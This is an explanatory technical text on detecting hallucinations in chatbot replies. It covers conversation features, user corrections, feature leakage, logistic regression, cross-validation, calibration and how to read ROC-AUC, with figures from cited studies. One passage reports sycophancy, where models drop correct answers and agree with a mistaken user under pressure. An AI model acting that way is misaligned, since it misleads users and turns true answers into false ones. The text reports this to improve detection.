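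A fairer test is to ask the same question at different points in a conversation. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, asking each one once alone and once at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. The models wrote their own replies to the earlier questions. Most models did slightly worse at the end of a conversation. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a score that combines false statements with contradicted facts rose from 3.5% to 3.8%. However, hallucination showed no clear relation to the number of turns or the length of the history. Longer conversations mainly made the answers wordier, so reply length and turn number may rise together without any increase in hallucination.

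The content of the history mattered more. For 100 finance questions, Chen and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with accurate ones written by people. Qwen-2.5-7B then hallucinated less than it did in the ordinary conversation or when it answered the question alone. In a second experiment, they took 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered without hallucinating and altered the turn just before each one. False statements related to the question increased hallucination much more than irrelevant material did. The score could only get worse because it started at no hallucination, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the kinds of alteration.

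Neergaard and colleagues also asked the same final question after 5, 10, 15 or 20 other turns. As the conversation grew, Phi-4-mini became more likely to answer correctly than wrongly, relative to shorter conversations, whatever the earlier turns contained. Qwen2.5-7B became significantly less accurate with length only when the earlier turns nudged it towards the wrong answer, and it said "I don't know" less often. These results come from small models answering yes-or-no questions, but they don't support a rule that later replies are always riskier.

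*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how a model's own earlier replies affect its last one, although it measured success at tasks such as coding and summarising, not hallucination. Five models received their instructions bit by bit over several turns. The researchers then replayed the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. On tasks with a clear pass or fail, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these changes are probably chance, because repeated runs of the same edit didn't always give the same result.

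Shortening the history didn't cause the improvement. On a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of each original reply gave almost the same gain as using the word once (0.068 against 0.069). Removing the history also lowered scores for some combinations of model and task, by 0.133 on coding and, for DeepSeek V3.2, by 0.149 overall. When Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time, the effect had almost no relation to how close that reply was to the end, so a turn counter can't identify the harmful replies.

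A better history feature is the risk score of the model's earlier replies, especially if the new reply repeats a name, figure or citation from one of them. Chen and colleagues found a modest correlation (0.25) between hallucination in the earlier turns and hallucination in the final answer. Errors also cluster in AuthenHallu's real chats, which suggests a similar link.

Self-contradiction is slower to compute. A language-inference model compares each sentence of the new reply with sentences from earlier replies and estimates whether both can be true. When they can't, at least one is false, so this is one of the few conversation features logically connected to error. But the false sentence may be the old one, and the new reply may be correcting it. Contradictions are also rare. In AuthenHallu, a detector that found every conflict with the conversation and nothing else would have a recall of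 3.6%, though longer chats would offer more opportunities for contradiction.

### The user's reaction

A program can detect corrections by searching the user's next message for phrases such as "that's wrong", or by asking a language model whether the user disputes the reply. It can detect repeated questions by measuring how similar two of the user's messages are in meaning. Both features can mislead, since users also object to a reply's tone or length.

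The main weakness of user corrections is that people usually ask about things they don't know, so they often can't tell when a reply is wrong. The absence of a correction is therefore weak evidence that the reply was true. Users are better placed to notice when a reply misrepresents a document they supplied or ignores what they said two turns ago. A correction feature will tend to catch these conflicts with the user's input and miss conflicts with outside facts, which were nearly twice as common in AuthenHallu.

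Studies of real chat logs, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, have measured how often users give negative feedback. To weight this feature in a risk score, the builder also needs to know how often negative feedback follows hallucinated replies and how often it follows sound ones. Suppose that users object to 20% of hallucinated replies and 10% of sound ones. If 30% of replies are hallucinated, an objection raises the chance of a hallucination from 30% to 46%. If users object to both kinds of reply equally often, the chance stays at 30%, even when the objections are angry.

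Simulated users may be a poor substitute for real ones when choosing features. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations from 146 people with 1,856 from language models playing the user, on tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a gift. The two groups differed in the feedback they gave and in how aware they were of hallucinations. Part of the difference in awareness may come from the measurement, because the people reported their own awareness while outside annotators rated the simulated users. Even so, a builder who fits a weight for user corrections on simulated chats should check it on real ones.

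A model's apology does not show that its earlier answer was wrong. Models often back down when a user challenges them, and they can give up correct answers too. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user sycophancy. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that the library opened in 1924, the user replies, "I'm sure it was 1911", and the chatbot apologises and agrees. A detector that uses the apology as a sign of error will flag the first reply, which was true, although the hallucination is in the second.

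What matters is how much more often the model backs down when it was wrong. For example, if it abandons 60% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right ones under pressure, and 30% of its answers are wrong to begin with, then

chance the first answer was wrong = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.45) = 0.36

The retreat has raised the estimate from 30% to 36%, which is hardly enough to justify a flag. A builder can measure the two rates by challenging the model on questions with known answers. The content of the challenge is often better evidence than the model's response to it. For example, a reviewer can check the claim "The plaque by the door gives 1924", while "Are you sure?" contains no information about the library.

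### Features that use later turns

Leakage occurs when a detector's test gives it information that it won't have in use. User reactions are the obvious source. Suppose that 40% of hallucinated replies and 5% of sound ones receive a correction. For a yes-or-no feature like this one,

ROC-AUC = 0.5 + (0.40 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.675

An offline test on finished conversations would give that figure. But when the reply first appears, no correction exists yet, so the feature has the same value for every reply and its ROC-AUC is 0.5. A score that combines it with other features can also suffer, because fitting may have relied on the corrections and given the other features too little weight.

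Some features leak information from later turns in ways that are harder to spot. The total number of turns in a conversation depends on what happened after the reply being scored, whereas the reply's turn number does not. An average reply length over the whole conversation includes later replies. A contradiction detector that compares every pair of replies will use the tenth reply to score the second. The safest procedure is to cut off each stored conversation at the moment when the operator needs the score and compute every feature from what remains. If a feature's value changes when the same code is run on the full conversation, that feature uses later turns.

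If annotators accept a user's correction without checking it, the label copies the feature that records the correction, and that feature will look far more accurate than it is.

Late features can still be useful. An operator reviewing past conversations can use every reaction in them, and a live system can warn the user about a previous reply once a correction arrives. The builder should fit and test the weights separately for each point at which the detector will run.

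| Feature | When it is available | Expected direction | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question | Before the reply | Higher risk | Earlier turns may make the meaning clear |
| Complex clauses in the question | Before the reply | Higher risk | A software count of clauses went with lower risk in the same study |
| Question length | Before the reply | Higher risk for open questions | Lower risk overall when some inputs include a passage with the answer |
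| Passage containing the answer | Before the reply | Lower risk | The model can still misread the passage |
| Obscure subject | Before the reply | Higher risk | Models more often decline to answer about invented subjects |
| Turn number | Before the reply | Uncertain | Rates rose in HalluHard's cited answers and fell in its coding replies |
| High risk score for an earlier reply | Before the reply | Higher risk | Most wrong references in HalluHard never reappeared |
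| Reply length | Once the reply is complete | Higher risk if one false claim decides the label | More detailed replies from a model that reasons longer can be safer |
| Hedging | Once the reply is complete | Uncertain | Models differ widely in how often they express doubt |
| New specifics without a source | Once the reply is complete | Higher risk | Correct details look the same, and a citation may not support the claim |
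| Contradiction with an earlier reply | Once the reply is complete | Higher risk | The new reply may be correcting an old error |
| User's correction | After the user's next message | Higher risk | Users can be wrong and miss errors on unfamiliar subjects |
| Repeated question | After the user's next message | Higher risk, weakly | The user may want a different style or more detail |
| Model backs down | After the model's next reply | Higher risk, weakly | The model may abandon a correct answer under pressure |

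## Combining features into one risk score

A detector has to combine the word count, the number of unsourced names and dates, and the number of hedges into one score. A builder can set each feature's weight by hand or fit the weights to labelled replies.

### Points set by hand

Ritika's blog post *I Got 96% Recall on LLM Hallucination Detection With No ML Model* describes a small checker with hand-set points. It compares an answer with a source text and adds one point for each of four signs: the answer is more than a tenth as long as the source, more than 40% of its words don't appear in the source, it repeats more than 20% of the question's words, or more than half of its numbers are missing from the source. Ritika ran the checker on 10,000 answers from HaluEval. Flagging every answer with at least one point caught 96% of the hallucinated ones, and 71% of the flags were right. Flagging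 only answers with at least three points caught just 38% of the hallucinated ones, but practically every flag was right.

A reviewer can see at once why this checker flagged an answer. However, Ritika tuned the cut-offs on HaluEval, so good results on HaluEval are weak evidence about other data. About half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, which implies that the one-point rule also flags about 39% of sound answers. Another weakness is that every sign is worth one point, regardless of how useful it is. Hallucinated answers repeated 39% of the question's words on average, compared with 2% for sound answers. The gap was much narrower for words missing from the source (46% against 30%).

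### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is a standard method for finding the weights from labelled replies. The builder first standardises each feature by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the feature varies. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above average, whether the feature counts words or dates.

The classifier multiplies each standardised feature by its weight and adds the results to a starting value, the intercept. The total is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a hallucination divided by the chance of a sound reply. A second formula converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

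log-odds = intercept + (weight₁ × feature₁) + (weight₂ × feature₂) + …

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose a builder fits a model with three features on a balanced set, where half the replies are hallucinated, and gets an intercept of 0. The table shows the log-odds calculation for two hypothetical replies.

| Feature | Average | Standard deviation | Weight | Reply A | Adds to log-odds | Reply B | Adds to log-odds |
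|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 120 | 60 | 0.5 | 180 (1 standardised) | 0.5 | 120 (0) | 0 |
| Unsourced specifics | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 7 (2) | 1.8 | 1 (−1) | −0.9 |
| Hedges | 2 | 2 | −0.4 | 1 (−0.5) | 0.2 | 4 (1) | −0.4 |
| Total | | | | | 2.5 | | −1.3 |

Reply A has a risk score of 0.92 and reply B a score of 0.21. Most of the difference comes from the specifics. Reply A also gains 0.2 for having fewer hedges than average, because a negative weight times a negative value is positive. Each weight gives a multiplier on the odds. For example, one more standard deviation of specifics multiplies the odds by e^0.9, or about 2.5, if the other features stay the same.

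To find the weights, the fitting program gives each training reply a penalty of −ln(score) if the reply is hallucinated and −ln(1 − score) if it is sound. Reply A would get a penalty of 0.08 if its label were "hallucinated" and 2.58 if it were "sound", so confident mistakes get large penalties. The program adjusts the weights little by little until no further change lowers the average penalty.

With few replies to train on, the program will also fit coincidences. If every hallucinated reply in the training set happened to contain a semicolon and no other reply did, the weight for semicolons would grow without limit. Regularisation prevents this by adding a penalty for large weights. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights and shrinks them all. An L1 penalty uses their absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes those features from the score.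 Standardising the features matters here too, because otherwise measuring length in hundreds of words instead of single words would make its weight a hundred times larger and increase the penalty on it.

The score of 0.92 is calculated as if half of all replies were hallucinated, as in the training set. Where hallucinations are rarer, the operator has to lower the score before reading it as the probability that the reply is hallucinated.

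### Why single weights are hard to interpret

The fitted weights are not a reliable list of causes. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the scikit-learn software library, shows why with a 1985 survey of 534 American workers. Wages rose with age in the raw data, but a model that also included work experience gave age a negative weight. Older people have usually worked longer, so the model had little information to separate the two effects. Across refits on different parts of the data, the weights for age and experience had opposite signs. Dropping age made the weight for experience much steadier.

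Reply length and the number of specifics have the same problem, since longer replies usually contain more names and dates. If the two standardised features were identical, a weight of 0.7 on each would give exactly the same scores as 1.6 on specifics and −0.2 on length. A builder who got the second pair might conclude that long replies are safer, although both pairs would fit the data equally well. The combined score can still work well if the features stay correlated in new data.

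One remedy is to remove near-duplicate features before fitting, as *InterpDetect* (2025) does for features taken from a model's internal states. Another is to refit on several subsets of the data and keep only the features that are selected consistently. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), which also uses internal states, applied an L1 penalty and kept the 99 features with non-zero weights in at least four of five fits.

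### Keeping the test separate from the fitting

Most builders test their weights by cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the labelled replies into five parts, fit on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. All the replies from one conversation should go into the same part. Otherwise the classifier can match a test reply to its conversation by topic or vocabulary and reuse a label from training.

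In AuthenHallu, which has two replies per conversation, a reply is hallucinated in 70% of cases when the other one is, and in 14% when the other is sound. A classifier that only recognised the conversation and copied the other reply's label would have a ROC-AUC of 0.78 (0.5 + (0.70 − 0.14) / 2) if the two replies fell on different sides of the split, but 0.5 on new conversations. Rewordings of one question, or several models' answers to it, also need to stay on the same side of the split.

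Choosing features can leak information too. If a builder tests 100 useless features on 100 hallucinated and 100 sound replies, the best will typically have a ROC-AUC of about 0.60 by luck alone. If the builder picks that feature first and cross-validates afterwards, the cross-validated ROC-AUC will also be inflated, because the builder used the test replies to choose the feature.

Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the features and the strength of the regularisation again in each round. The builder sets aside one fifth of the conversations, divides the rest into smaller parts, and uses those parts to make the choice. The builder then refits the chosen version on the whole four-fifths and scores the held-out fifth. After five rounds, every reply has a score from weights fitted without it. The rounds may select different features, so the average result describes the whole procedure.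 To get the final weights, the builder runs the same procedure once more on all the data.

The averages and standard deviations for standardising must come from the training part as well. So must any cut-off chosen to maximise F1.

### Features designed with clinicians

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for mental-health chatbots. Clinicians, administrators, patients and carers labelled 4,418 replies and found 87 hallucinations, or 1.97%. Experts helped choose the features, and a language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 on features such as contradictions, invented names, hedging and professional tone. A classifier combined these ratings with the model's overall judgements of hallucination and omission (leaving out something important). All the features come from the user's message and the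 reply, but extracting them takes several model calls.

In one reply, the chatbot falsely introduced itself as "a licensed mental health professional". The judge model rated the reply only 2 out of 10 for hallucination, but the classifier put the probability of hallucination at 0.79. When another reply recommended talking to a "mental health professional (like me)", the classifier's probability was only 0.0005. Hussain and colleagues attribute this miss to the judge's low rating and to the hedged language that suits a distressed user. A classifier that lowers its risk score for hedged language can therefore miss a false claim in a reply that hedges out of tact.

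They tried six language models as extractors and eight kinds of classifier. For each extractor, they report the three classifiers with the best results, and the table gives the lowest and highest ROC-AUC among those three.

| Model that extracted the features | Lowest ROC-AUC | Highest ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.594 (support vector machine) | 0.633 (logistic regression) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.691 (logistic regression) | 0.721 (LightGBM) |
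| GPT-4o | 0.713 (SAINT) | 0.737 (logistic regression and a neural network) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.770 (neural network) | 0.774 (LightGBM) |
| o3 | 0.710 (XGBoost) | 0.791 (random forest) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.716 (XGBoost) | 0.802 (logistic regression) |

Logistic regression performed about as well as more complex methods such as LightGBM, XGBoost and random forests, which combine many decision trees. The extractor seems to matter more than the classifier, but the sample was too small to rank them with confidence. The tests used 174 replies, 87 of each kind, so each of the five test parts held about 35. For most combinations, the ROC-AUC varied between parts with a standard deviation of around 0.1.

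The paper's main result, an F1 of 0.717, is only modestly better than the 0.667 achieved by flagging every reply in a balanced sample. Accuracy is more informative. The extracted features reach 75%, compared with 67% for 29 simple text counts such as length, punctuation and hedging words. Hussain and colleagues also compare their F1 with a score of 0.15 for GPT-5 as a judge, but the two scores aren't comparable. GPT-5 caught only 15% of hallucinations, so its reported accuracy of 94% would be impossible on a balanced sample, and it must have been tested on a different mix of replies. At the real hallucination rate of about 2%, roughly one in fifteen of the new detector's flags would be correct.

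On a public dataset of 994 mental-health exchanges, the same kind of features reached a ROC-AUC of 0.913. This result also came from cross-validation within the dataset, not from testing frozen weights.

### A weighted average of confidence scores

Bouchard and Chauhan combined scores from sampling, token probabilities and judges, rather than conversation features. Their combined confidence is a weighted average with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A search program tries different weights on graded answers, keeps the weights that give the highest ROC-AUC, then picks the threshold that gives the best F1. It can also choose the weights and threshold together.

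Restricting the weights to positive values makes the score easy to explain, but higher values of every feature must then mean higher risk. It is unclear whether hedging signals higher or lower risk, so a feature like this can't be included until its sign is chosen.

In five-fold cross-validation on answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the average ranked first or second by ROC-AUC on four of six benchmarks. The F1 results below measure how well each method identified correct answers.

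| Benchmark | Weighted average | Best single score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| NQ-Open (open questions) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| PopQA (open questions) | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| AI2-ARC (multiple choice) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CSQA (multiple choice) | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The average beat the best single score on one benchmark, tied on two and did worse on three. This is a demanding comparison, because the best single score differed between benchmarks and nobody knows in advance which it will be. In these tests, combining scores mostly helped by protecting against the choice of a bad one. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression and found that most single scores outperformed it, though they give no figures.

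### A classifier with calibrated scores

In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) wanted scores that work as probabilities. Their detector needs the source text that a reply is supposed to follow. It cuts the source and reply into windows of 320 tokens and uses two language-inference models to estimate whether each piece of source supports or contradicts the reply. Its features are the averages and maximums of those estimates, the lengths of both texts, the ratio of those lengths, and the overlap in wording. They combined these features using logistic regression for summaries and dialogue. For question answering, they used a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

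Calibration then adjusts the classifier's output to match how often replies with that output are hallucinated. If only 60% of replies scored near 0.8 are hallucinated, the calibrated score for such replies becomes 0.6. For summaries and dialogue, calibration used isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the observed frequencies. For question answering, it used Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve.

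On HaluEval, the F1 was 0.776 for summaries, 0.739 for dialogue and 0.979 for question answering. Removing the simple counts lowered the F1 for summaries by only 1.3 points, so most of the performance came from the language-inference models. The average gap between the calibrated probabilities and the observed frequencies was between 0.005 and 0.013. Goswami and Kurra did not train the classifier on the replies it scored, but they appear to have fitted the calibration and chosen the thresholds on the same predictions that they used to measure performance. The reported gaps are therefore probably too small, because a step function fitted to a set of frequencies will naturally match them.

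The probabilities also allow the detector to leave uncertain cases unclassified. When it left out about a tenth of the summaries, precision rose from 0.71 to 0.80.

### Does an extra feature help?

A new feature may predict hallucination by itself and still add nothing to a score the operator already has. Comparing the detector with and without the feature shows whether it helps. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. Their feature was training-data coverage, meaning how often the words of a question or answer occur in the model's training text. They used RedPajama, a family of small models whose training text is public, and counted short token sequences in a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens.

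The first feature was the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens in its answer. The other features were the log-probability of the prompt and the most promising counts for the question and the answer. The table shows accuracy on balanced test sets for a small decision tree, a classifier that uses up to three yes-or-no questions about the features.

| Benchmark | Answer probability alone | With raw counts and prompt probability |
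|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% |

The first two gains are small. The third looks large, but the tree was a weak baseline on NQ-Open, where a plain cut-off on answer probability reached 64.2%. Results on NQ-Open also varied widely between random splits. The tree's accuracy fell to 55.2% when the researchers replaced the raw counts with a score for how predictable each sequence was.

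Part of the improvement may have little to do with knowledge. In one analysis of NQ-Open, a decision tree put 57 hallucinated answers on a single branch. All the published examples from that branch contain only the letter Q and a colon, copied from the prompt's format, and a one-line rule would catch such answers. The researchers also picked the counts by their ROC-AUC before testing the classifiers, which inflates the gains if they used the test questions to choose. Coverage may therefore help a little where token probabilities are unreliable, but few operators could use it because most companies don't publish their training text.

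### Equal weights

Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a simple sum of standardised features often predicts new cases as well as or better than regression with fitted weights. He compared the two methods on psychological data, using the correlation between prediction and outcome.

| Outcome to predict | People | Features | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
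|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' first-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Staff ratings of students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights work because moderate changes to the weights barely alter a sum. If two features are uncorrelated, a score that counts the first double still has a correlation of 0.80 with one that counts the second double. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimated that regression starts to outperform equal weights at 15 to 20 cases per feature, and it did so in the study with 861 patients, which had 78 per feature. The mental-health chatbot study had 174 replies and at least 13 features, which is at most about 13 replies per feature, so equal weights would have been a useful comparison there.

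The method requires standardised features, because otherwise the one with the largest numbers will dominate the score. The builder must also know whether each feature raises or lowers the risk, and that direction must stay the same whatever values the other features take. Unsourced specifics probably meet this requirement, but question length and hedging don't, because neither shifts the risk in a reliable direction.

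In the worked example, equal weights with the same signs give reply A a total of 3.5 and reply B −2, so A still ranks above B. Other pairs can change order. With equal weights, a reply two standard deviations longer than average and otherwise typical would outrank one with 1.5 standard deviations more specifics, but the fitted weights rank the second reply higher. The totals aren't probabilities, and converting them still requires labelled replies for calibration.

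## What ROC-AUC says and what it leaves out

Equal weights and fitted weights can rank the same replies differently, and builders usually compare such rankings by ROC-AUC. It is the primary measure in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, and in *HalluScan* (2026), which also reports precision, recall, F1, calibration error and speed. The extra figures are necessary because two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can give very different results in use.

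### From a table of counts to a curve

Suppose a detector scores ten labelled replies. The four hallucinated replies score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The six sound ones score 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.65, the detector flags three replies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sound | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of hallucinated replies that the detector flags, here 2/4 or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of sound replies that it flags, 1/6 or 17%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are hallucinated, 2/3 or 67%. Precision also depends on how many replies of each kind there are, because it is calculated from a column of the table, while the other two measures are each calculated from a single row.

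Other thresholds give other rates:

| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | No flags | 60% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 25% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 17% | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| 0.55 | 17% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.45 | 33% | 75% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.35 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 100% | 57% | 70% |
| 0.15 | 83% | 100% | 44% | 50% |
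| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis). As the threshold falls, the curve rises by a quarter of the plot's height each time the threshold passes a hallucinated reply and moves right by a sixth of the width each time it passes a sound one. These steps divide the plot into 24 equal rectangles, one for each pairing of the four hallucinated replies with the six sound ones. Nineteen of the rectangles lie under the curve, so the area under it is 19/24, or about 0.79.

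Comparing the pairs directly gives the same answer. The hallucinated reply with a score of 0.9 outranks all six sound replies, those with 0.7 and 0.6 outrank five each, and the one with 0.3 outranks three, so 19 of the 24 pairs are correctly ordered.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. In their example, one reader rated scans of 109 patients, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Pairing each abnormal scan with each normal one makes 2,958 pairs, and the reader gave both scans the same rating in 310 of them. With each tie counted as half a correct pair, the area was 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911, so a coarse scale slightly understates how well the reader could separate the scans. The same applies to a judge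 model that rates replies from 1 to 10.

### What 0.5 and 0.79 mean

A score unrelated to hallucination has an expected ROC-AUC of 0.5, because it is as likely to rank a hallucinated reply below a sound one as above it. A value well below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) reports results for RadFlag, a black-box detector (one that needs no access to the model's internals), on models that answer questions about medical images. RadFlag had a ROC-AUC of 0.37 on answers from MedGemma-4B, and reversing its scores would give 0.63. On answers from the larger MedGemma-27B, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.55, which the same reversal would lower to 0.45. A builder should therefore choose the direction of a score on training data and keep it for the test.

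A yes-or-no feature has only one useful point on the curve, so the calculation used earlier for user corrections gives its area:

ROC-AUC = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

The formula follows from comparing pairs of one hallucinated and one sound reply. A pair is ordered correctly when the hallucinated reply has the feature and the sound one lacks it, and tied when both have it or both lack it. Some papers also apply this formula to detectors with graded scores. *Immune Centroids Oversampling Method for Binary Classification*, for instance, gives it as the way to compute AUC. For the ten replies at a threshold of 0.65, the formula gives 0.67 instead of 0.79 because it ignores the order of the replies on each side of the threshold. Two published AUCs may therefore not be comparable unless both come from the full range of scores.

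Accuracy is the share of all replies that the detector classifies correctly, and it depends on the threshold. For the ten replies it ranges from 40% to 80%, while the ROC-AUC is always 0.79, which people often misread as "79% accurate". *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its ROC-AUC was 0.91, but at the commonly recommended threshold of 10% it classified only 79% of 894 patients correctly. The low threshold caught 414 of the 434 cancers and produced 164 false alarms. Accuracy can also be higher than ROC-AUC. Where 3% of replies are hallucinated, a program that never flags anything is 97% accurate and has a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

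### How prevalence changes precision

The operator of a detector usually wants to know how many of its flags will be correct. ROC-AUC can't answer this, because it compares one hallucinated reply with one sound reply however rare hallucinations are. Precision requires the prevalence too:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The table applies this formula to a detector with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%.

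| Hallucinated replies per 1,000 | Hallucinations flagged | Sound replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, as in a balanced benchmark | 350 | 100 | 78% |
| 314, the rate in AuthenHallu | 220 | 137 | 62% |
| 48, OpenAI's rate of major errors for gpt-5-thinking | 34 | 190 | 15% |
| 30 | 21 | 194 | 10% |

At 3% prevalence, a reviewer has to read about ten flagged replies to find one hallucination. To raise precision to 50% with the same recall, the builder would need to cut the false positive rate from 20% to about 2.2%. The table uses the same recall and false positive rate in every row, but a newer model may make subtler errors, and then recall could fall along with prevalence.

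When prevalence changes, ROC-AUC stays the same only if the replies of each kind are as hard to classify as before. Sound replies that are easy to classify inflate it, as refusals do. For example, adding six replies such as "You're welcome!", each with a score of 0.05, to the ten above raises the ROC-AUC from 0.79 to 0.90 (43/48), because all 24 new pairs are in the right order.

### Order without calibration

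ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by 100 would leave it at 0.79. But the ten replies would then score between 0.001 and 0.009, and an operator with a threshold of 0.50 would flag none of them.

The ovarian model had a milder form of this problem. Its ROC-AUC was 0.91, but Van Calster and colleagues found 23% more cancers than its probabilities predicted. The builder of a hallucination detector can check for this fault with a calibration plot, grouping replies with similar scores and plotting each group's average score against the share that are hallucinated. *HalluScan* uses ten groups and averages the gaps between the two, giving larger groups more weight. This average depends on how the builder forms the groups and doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, so the plot is more informative.

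### Recall at a low false positive rate

A busy service may be able to tolerate false alarms on only 1% of its sound replies. Most of the ROC curve is then irrelevant, because it describes thresholds that the operator would never use. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated two classifiers whose ROC-AUCs hide this difference. In the first simulation, the positive cases have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 while the negative cases cluster near 0. In the second, the positive cases cluster near 1 while the negative cases are spread evenly. Both score distributions have a ROC-AUC of 0.80, but they imply very different recall:

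| False positive rate | Recall, negatives clustered near 0 | Recall, positives clustered near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 4% |
| 10% | 56% | 34% |
| 50% | 84% | 94% |

If these were hallucination detectors screening 10,000 replies, 300 of them hallucinated, a 1% false positive rate would mean 97 false alarms. At that rate, one detector would catch about 95 of the 300 hallucinated replies and the other about 12.

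Recall at a fixed false positive rate measures this directly. McNeil and Hanley (1984) discussed it as an index for medical tests and showed how to calculate its confidence limits. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), which concerns detectors that read a model's internal states, reports recall at a 1% false positive rate because this measure can matter more than AUC when monitoring is costly.

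Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate depends on a few high-scoring sound replies, so it is imprecise in small tests. In a test with 100 sound replies, a 1% rate means one false alarm, which at a fixed threshold is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. With ten false alarms in 1,000 sound replies, the range narrows to 0.5% to 1.8%. A builder who wants to report recall at 1% therefore needs at least 1,000 sound replies, and preferably several thousand.

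Richardson and colleagues prefer a partial ROC-AUC, which covers only false positive rates up to 10%. They compared how well a specialised model and a simple baseline predicted which parts of an antibody bind to its target. The full ROC-AUCs were close (0.89 and 0.87), but the partial areas, rescaled so that chance is 0.5, differed by 0.07. Van Calster and colleagues object that a partial area loses the simple meaning of the full one and that the tolerable false positive rate depends on prevalence. For an operator with a set limit on false alarms, recall at that limit is easier to use than either area.

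### How precise is a measured ROC-AUC?

Another sample of replies would give a somewhat different ROC-AUC. Hanley and McNeil provide a formula for its standard error, the typical size of this sampling variation. For a ROC-AUC of *A*, measured on *h* hallucinated and *s* sound replies,

standard error = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*h* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*s* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*h* × *s*)}

*Q*₁ is the chance that two random hallucinated replies both score higher than the same sound reply, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one hallucinated reply scores higher than two random sound ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them from the ROC-AUC, *A*, as *A*/(2 − *A*) and 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). With a ROC-AUC of 0.75 and 100 replies of each kind, *Q*₁ is 0.600, *Q*₂ is 0.643 and the standard error is 0.034. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.82.

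| Hallucinated replies | Sound replies | 95% interval for a ROC-AUC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.61 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| 251 | 549 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.63 to 0.87 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many replies. The rarer kind of reply limits the precision. In the last row, the result is still very uncertain with 10,000 sound replies because there are only 20 hallucinations. In the mental-health chatbot study by Hussain and colleagues, the best ROC-AUC was 0.802. This formula gives it an interval of about 0.74 to 0.87, which includes the runner-up's 0.791.

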